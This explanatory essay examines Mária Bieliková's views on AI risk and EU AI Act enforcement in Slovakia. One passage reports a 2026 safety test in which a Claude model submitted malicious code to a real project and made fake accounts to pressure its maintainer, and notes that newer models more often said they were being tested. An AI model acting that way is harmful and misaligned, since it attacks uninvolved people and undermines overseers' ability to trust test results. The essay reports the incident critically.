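The ESET interviewer asked whether AI researchers should take a more active part in making policy. Bieliková thought they still did too little of this work, partly because society judges researchers mainly by the number of papers they publish, which leaves little room for policy advocacy. She wanted to create space for such work but did not say how, for example whether promotion criteria should change.

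Much of what she described happens before anyone writes a law. KInIT's specialists in ethics and regulation help researchers and companies assess the risks of their products. Philosophers and lawyers suggest ways to handle those risks, and engineers start asking questions they hadn't considered. She also said it has become standard for reviews of papers on language processing and recommender systems to cover ethics. She acknowledged that this work can be expensive and thought it needed demand from a critical mass of people.

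She gave her work on the HLEG as an example of direct involvement. She told Haraj that the group's mix of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and practitioners mattered, and that women played an important role because they brought different perspectives. She described its two documents on trustworthy AI as among the most quoted and used, including outside the EU. She was assessing her own group's work, and citations alone don't show that the documents changed what companies did.

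### Whether the danger comes only from people

Much of this rests on Bieliková's view that the danger lies with the people who sell and use AI systems. She told Beňo that the systems don't understand what they produce and therefore have no agenda, but that these people do. She said much the same in the ESET interview, where she called o3 a significant advance but thought the technology of the time was not quite close to artificial general intelligence.

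She explained the idea best to Haraj, with the example of social networks. People choose a goal for the algorithm, such as keeping users on the platform. The algorithm finds signals that predict this, and since users react more to vulgar or expressive posts, it promotes them without any understanding that this is bad. Someone at the company can then change the goal, or leave it alone because it makes money. She defended the developers, saying they had not built the networks with malicious intent and that bad intentions usually come later.

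Her account of how a feed goes wrong is convincing, and it comes from her own field. But in her example the harm starts before anyone intends it. So although a machine has no intentions, its users aren't the only source of danger.

During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and found that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

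Her remarks again predate the test by well over a year. She could reply that none of this requires a machine with intentions. People trained the model, connected it to the internet and ran it with its cyber safeguards off. As with the social network, they set up a process that produced something bad.

That may be right about intentions, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the danger lies in how people use AI. The model attacked during a safety test, where no customer could have misused it, so an age limit or a ban on certain uses would not have helped, though rules for how companies train and test models might have. The case also strengthens her demand in the WeLiveSecurity interview that researchers study the models themselves, and not only with their creators' standardised tests. Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked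 less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested.

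## 2025 and 2026: enforcing the AI Act in a small country

Bieliková wants society to limit how people use AI, and the AI Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities. In 2021, she and her co-authors doubted that every member state could enforce the law. The last two concerns in their paper on the draft were about countries with too few experts and public authorities that escape fines. Slovakia is now a good test of both concerns. Its AI law should take effect on 1 January 2027, 17 months after the EU's deadline for naming national authorities.

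### A stronger EU body

Mesarčík and colleagues thought some member states might lack the money and especially the staff to supervise AI thoroughly. They worried most about large-scale algorithms on international platforms such as social networks. The draft Act offered national authorities little help beyond an advisory board.

The authors wanted a more active EU body that would hear appeals in cases about large-scale systems and guide national authorities for a limited time. They pointed to the European Data Protection Board, which can settle disputes over which national authority is responsible. They also mentioned a group in which member states share good practice on cybersecurity.

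The guidance would probably help a small country more than the appeals would. An appeal body can only review decisions, and an authority without specialists may never make one. The time limit seems optimistic, though, because a small office can lose most of its expertise when two or three people leave for better-paid jobs. The paper gives no reason for the limit.

Under the final Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so small countries like Slovakia don't need a team that can test the largest language models. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, coordinates and advises national authorities but does not hear appeals.

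The closest thing to an appeal is the safeguard procedure in Article 81. Suppose Slovakia ordered a hiring tool off its market and Germany objected within three months. The Commission would then decide whether the order was justified, and if it was, every member state would have to act against the tool. A small authority can therefore have a lot of influence if it makes a good case. But the company can't start the procedure itself and would have to go to a national court.

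The Act also requires each country to give its authorities enough money, equipment and permanent staff, with expertise ranging from AI and cybersecurity to fundamental rights. It offers only limited help to countries that are short of such experts. National authorities can call on a panel of independent scientists, but may have to pay for it.

Many countries were late in naming their national authorities. In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission listed these delays among the problems that could raise compliance costs and slow innovation. It also proposed that the AI Office oversee AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This is close to what Bieliková and her co-authors wanted for social networks, although the AI Office would supervise these systems directly instead of hearing appeals.

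### Fines for public authorities

The 2021 draft let each member state decide whether, and to what extent, its public authorities could face fines. EU data-protection law has a similar option. Mesarčík and colleagues cited research showing that 21 member states had used it to exclude or change such fines, and they expected the same with AI. They accepted that some legal systems don't allow fines against public authorities, but wanted the exemption to be as narrow as possible.

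Their main argument was that public authorities provide essential services, so the authorities' mistakes are more likely to violate people's rights. This is convincing, because a person who is refused a loan can try another bank, but the welfare office is usually the only place to apply for a benefit.

The usual objection to fining public authorities is that taxpayers pay the fine. The paper responds that public authorities should set the standard for obeying the law, and that taxpayers have a right to know about violations and respond to them democratically. But this is a better argument for publishing the decision than for imposing a fine. A large fine could also force a small town to cut the services the rules protect.

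Article 99 of the final Act requires each country to set rules on the extent to which authorities may fine public bodies. Lawmakers dropped the word "whether" from the draft, which is a small step towards what the authors wanted, though a country could still restrict such fines heavily. The EU's own institutions can be fined at most €1.5 million for a prohibited practice, far less than a large company can. Modest fines like these would answer part of the objection about taxpayers.

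The question matters in Slovakia because the state plans to use a lot of AI. MIRRI's *Strategický prístup k AI v podmienkach Slovenskej republiky* (2026), a ministry presentation from February, sets a target of automating 40% of rule-based administrative processes by 2030. It also plans 12 AI assistants for common life situations and the use of AI in 20 key decision-making processes. The planned safeguards include a central register of the state's AI systems and a compulsory fundamental rights assessment for every system that affects citizens. A person would always have the final say in critical decisions. It is unclear whether the Slovak bill would allow fines against an office that ignored the AI Act.

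### The Slovak AI law

The AI Act applies directly in Slovakia, but the country needs its own law to establish who enforces it and how. MIRRI, the digital ministry, drafted the bill.

| Date | What happened or should happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | MIRRI opens a three-week consultation on the draft |
| 2 August 2025 | EU deadline for naming national authorities |
| 1 January 2026 | Start date originally planned for the law |
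| 13 August 2026 | The draft is on its way to the government's Legislative Council |
| 26 August 2026 | The government backs MIRRI as coordinator of AI supervision |
| 1 January 2027 | Start date now planned |

The original start date comes from Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*, a summary by a network of law firms. Teraz.sk's *MIRRI* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the bill also covered two EU laws on data sharing. Parliament must also pass the bill, and it is unclear how far it had progressed there by early December 2026.

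The bans in Article 5 have applied to Slovak companies since February 2025, but the law that sets out who investigates and penalises violations has not taken effect. This delay matters less for high-risk systems, because the EU postponed the duties that apply to them. If the law takes effect on time, the Slovak authorities will have 11 months to prepare before the Annex III duties begin.

Under the draft, MIRRI is the main supervisor and other authorities cover their own sectors. Among other countries, Lithuania picked its communications regulator, while Finland planned to divide the work among 11 bodies. Sectoral authorities know the organisations they inspect, but a country with few AI specialists can't easily spread them across several offices.

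MIRRI's independence is a bigger problem, because the ministry promotes AI in government and would also set standards for its use. The February presentation included a new Office for Digital Integrity, which would have handled supervision, but it is not clear whether the bill still includes it. A separate office could have separated the people who introduce AI systems from the people who check them.

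#### The ombudsman's objections

The Slovak ombudsman raised the same problem in *Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o organizácii štátnej správy* (2026), his objections to the draft law. He asked what should happen if MIRRI itself violated people's rights. He has the power to investigate the ministry, but said he would need computer scientists to do it properly and a larger budget to pay them.

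In November 2024, Slovakia had named him and the data-protection office as the authorities that protect fundamental rights in cases involving high-risk AI. Nobody had discussed this with him beforehand. He later learned in talks with the ministry that it had acted under time pressure.

The ombudsman's legal powers are too narrow for his role under the AI Act. The Act lets authorities like his demand documents about high-risk systems, but only within their own jurisdiction. His jurisdiction covers public authorities, with exceptions such as courts, prosecutors and police investigators. So if a bank's credit-scoring system discriminated against applicants, he couldn't demand the bank's documents. He suggested considering a role for the national human-rights centre and the commissioners for children and for people with disabilities.

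The draft would also have required every serious incident affecting fundamental rights to be reported to him, including those he had no power to investigate. It didn't specify what he should do with the reports. The accompanying budget included money for MIRRI's training, coordination and technical support, but none for the other public bodies with new duties.

This is very close to what Bieliková and her co-authors feared in 2021. The government may have changed the bill before August, so some of the objections may be out of date, but better wording alone can't solve the staffing problem.

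### The January 2025 submission on prohibited practices

KInIT had also tried to influence how authorities would interpret the bans. On 10 January 2025, KInIT announced that it and the Slovak Academy of Sciences had contributed to the Commission's consultation on Article 5. The announcement does not name Bieliková, although the subject is close to her research.

KInIT argued that recommender systems, especially on social media, already harm vulnerable people. It gave several examples:

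- The systems worsen the financial losses of people who buy compulsively.
- They recommend triggering content to people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).
- They draw children and young people into unhealthy habits and addictions.

It also mentioned people with eating disorders and ADHD. The announcement offers no figures for how often any of this happens.

The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion, which makes it easier to apply to a recommender designed only to increase clicks.

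Even so, the ban covers some of KInIT's examples more clearly than others. Children are clearly covered because of their age, and a feed that makes them use an app compulsively changes their behaviour. For a compulsive buyer, the changed behaviour and financial harm are easy to see, but a regulator would have to decide whether the condition counts as a disability. Long-term PTSD could count as one, but the ban might not apply if a distressing video does serious harm without changing the person's behaviour.

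The Commission's guidelines are clearest about children. One of their examples of a banned system is a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards so that they keep playing. This supports KInIT's general concern, though it doesn't show that the Commission got the idea from the institute. The guidelines can't extend the ban to harms that the law leaves out.

KInIT also compared the way platforms analyse behaviour to social scoring, and said personalised content could treat people unfairly or trap them in bubbles of disinformation. The comparison is a stretch, because although platforms evaluate people over time, a feed full of bad videos is not obviously the kind of unfavourable treatment that the ban on social scoring targets. Under certain conditions, the guidelines leave ordinary targeted advertising outside the ban.

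The Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, and KInIT feared that organisations would use safety as a pretext. It mentioned the frequent but unfounded threats against Slovak institutions. A school that received such a threat might install cameras to look for angry or nervous pupils. The guidelines limit "safety" to protecting life and health, and they require the use to be strictly necessary and proportionate. The school could still try to use the exception, since a threat of violence concerns people's lives, but it would have to justify watching every pupil's face because of a threat that was probably a hoax.

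The institute also suggested rewording the ban on biometric categorisation, which covers systems that infer traits such as religion or political opinions from people's bodies. The consultation was about guidelines, so it was the wrong place to ask for changes to the law.

### Who can afford AI

At ITAPA, a Slovak conference on digital government, Bieliková talked about the resources that AI requires. According to the abstract in ITAPA's *Who can afford artificial intelligence today?*, modern models need a lot of data, talented experts and powerful computers. She then asked whether everyone has access to AI innovations and what harm they do to the environment. The talk is undated, and the abstract doesn't include her answers. Her question about the environment is similar to the first of the high-risk areas that she and her co-authors proposed in 2021.

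She also took part in a panel with a software architect from Red Hat, an interior-ministry official and the president of the Slovak Academy of Sciences. According to ITAPA's *Fire Side Chat*, the participants agreed that Slovakia needs more trust between science, business and the state, better access to data and sensible infrastructure. They thought the country was good at writing strategies but bad at carrying them out and at accepting the risk of failure. ITAPA attributes these conclusions to the panel as a whole and none to Bieliková individually.

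The government's December 2025 AI vision describes similar problems. MIRRI SR found that ministries bought AI tools separately, and that much of the state's data was too messy for machine learning. Officials switched between fearing they would break data-protection law and using unsecured public chatbots. Many companies had not finished the first stages of digitalisation. Only a third of the companies that had started a digital transformation were taking steps to use AI.

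To limit costs, the vision proposes that the state adapt open models to Slovak data on its own computers instead of training a large model from scratch. The state would also buy licences centrally and reserve computing power for start-ups and researchers. Adapting a model seems sensible for a small country because it costs far less than building one, but it still requires clean data and skilled people.

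The first chapter opens with a quotation from Bieliková, taken from a 2025 book on AI by Filip Hanker, Ján Trangel and Maroš Žofčin. She said AI would increasingly affect work and entertainment, and that people had grown up with technology but not with technology that develops exponentially. She added that AI could suddenly enter many areas and that nobody could overlook this. The passage is about the spread of AI, not regulation, and does not show that she supports the government's plans or had even read them.

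Since then, the state has kept creating coordinating bodies. TASR's *Government to Set-up New Council for Digital Transformation and AI* (2026) reported that the cabinet approved a new advisory council for digital transformation and AI in April 2026. MIRRI's February presentation also included an AI ethics board, although CERAI, the ethics committee Bieliková chaired, already advises the ministry. Coordination might prevent some waste, but these bodies could also compete for the same few experts.

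KInIT helps firms more directly through its work on the risks of their products and its plain-language guides to the AI Act, which include a blog series and a longer introduction published in August 2025. A free guide can help a small firm work out whether its product is high-risk, which is often the first thing it needs to know, but it can't replace an assessment of the product itself.

### Other Slovak views on regulation

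Some speakers at ITAPA worried more about bureaucracy than about weak enforcement. In an address summarised by ITAPA, one speaker warned that growing bureaucracy around the AI Act could let the United States and Asian countries get ahead. The speaker preferred principles to detailed rules, arguing that these always lag behind the technology, but also wanted strict oversight of misuse. According to ITAPA, a state secretary and a technology-company representative agreed in another discussion that the number of European rules burdens start-ups in particular. The state secretary wanted Slovakia to avoid "gold-plating", or adding national requirements to EU rules.

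Bieliková shares part of this concern. In 2021, she feared that certification could become a business that held back development without reducing risks. She and her co-authors also wanted a general transparency rule with the details left for later, which resembles the call for principles. But they wanted the law to cover more harmful uses, whereas the speakers at ITAPA mainly wanted it to be less of an obstacle.

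The objection to detailed rules is also weaker in a country with few inspectors, because the authority has to work out what a broad principle means in each case, and that takes more expertise than checking whether a company has kept its logs for six months. Small firms have the same difficulty, since they can't afford a lawyer to interpret every principle.

In September, Teraz.sk's *ZMOS* (2026) reported a different complaint from the chair of ZMOS, the association of Slovak towns and municipalities, who argued that a single law can't deal with AI. This is probably right, since a town that buys an AI system also has to follow data-protection and procurement law. On 1 December, Teraz.sk's *Katriak* (2026) reported a defence of the EU's approach as good for both people and the economy, along with a comparison of AI to fire as a good servant but a bad master.

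Prime Minister Robert Fico used the strongest language. On 13 November he called for "hard" regulation of AI and said the issue was moving to the very front of the EU's agenda, according to Teraz.sk's *Fico* (2026). Bieliková also wants limits on AI, but that doesn't make her a supporter of Fico's position, because she has put more emphasis on research into AI's effects and on leaving people room to try new things. Without waiting for Brussels, his government could toughen its own enforcement by paying for the specialists the ombudsman requested.

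Bieliková has made no known public statement on the Slovak AI bill or the Digital Omnibus, though she may have commented at an event or in a broadcast that left no written record. The 2021 paper suggests that she would want well-staffed supervisors and few exemptions for public authorities. But the paper is five years old, has four authors, and can't show what she thinks of a ministry supervising itself or of the decision to postpone the high-risk rules.
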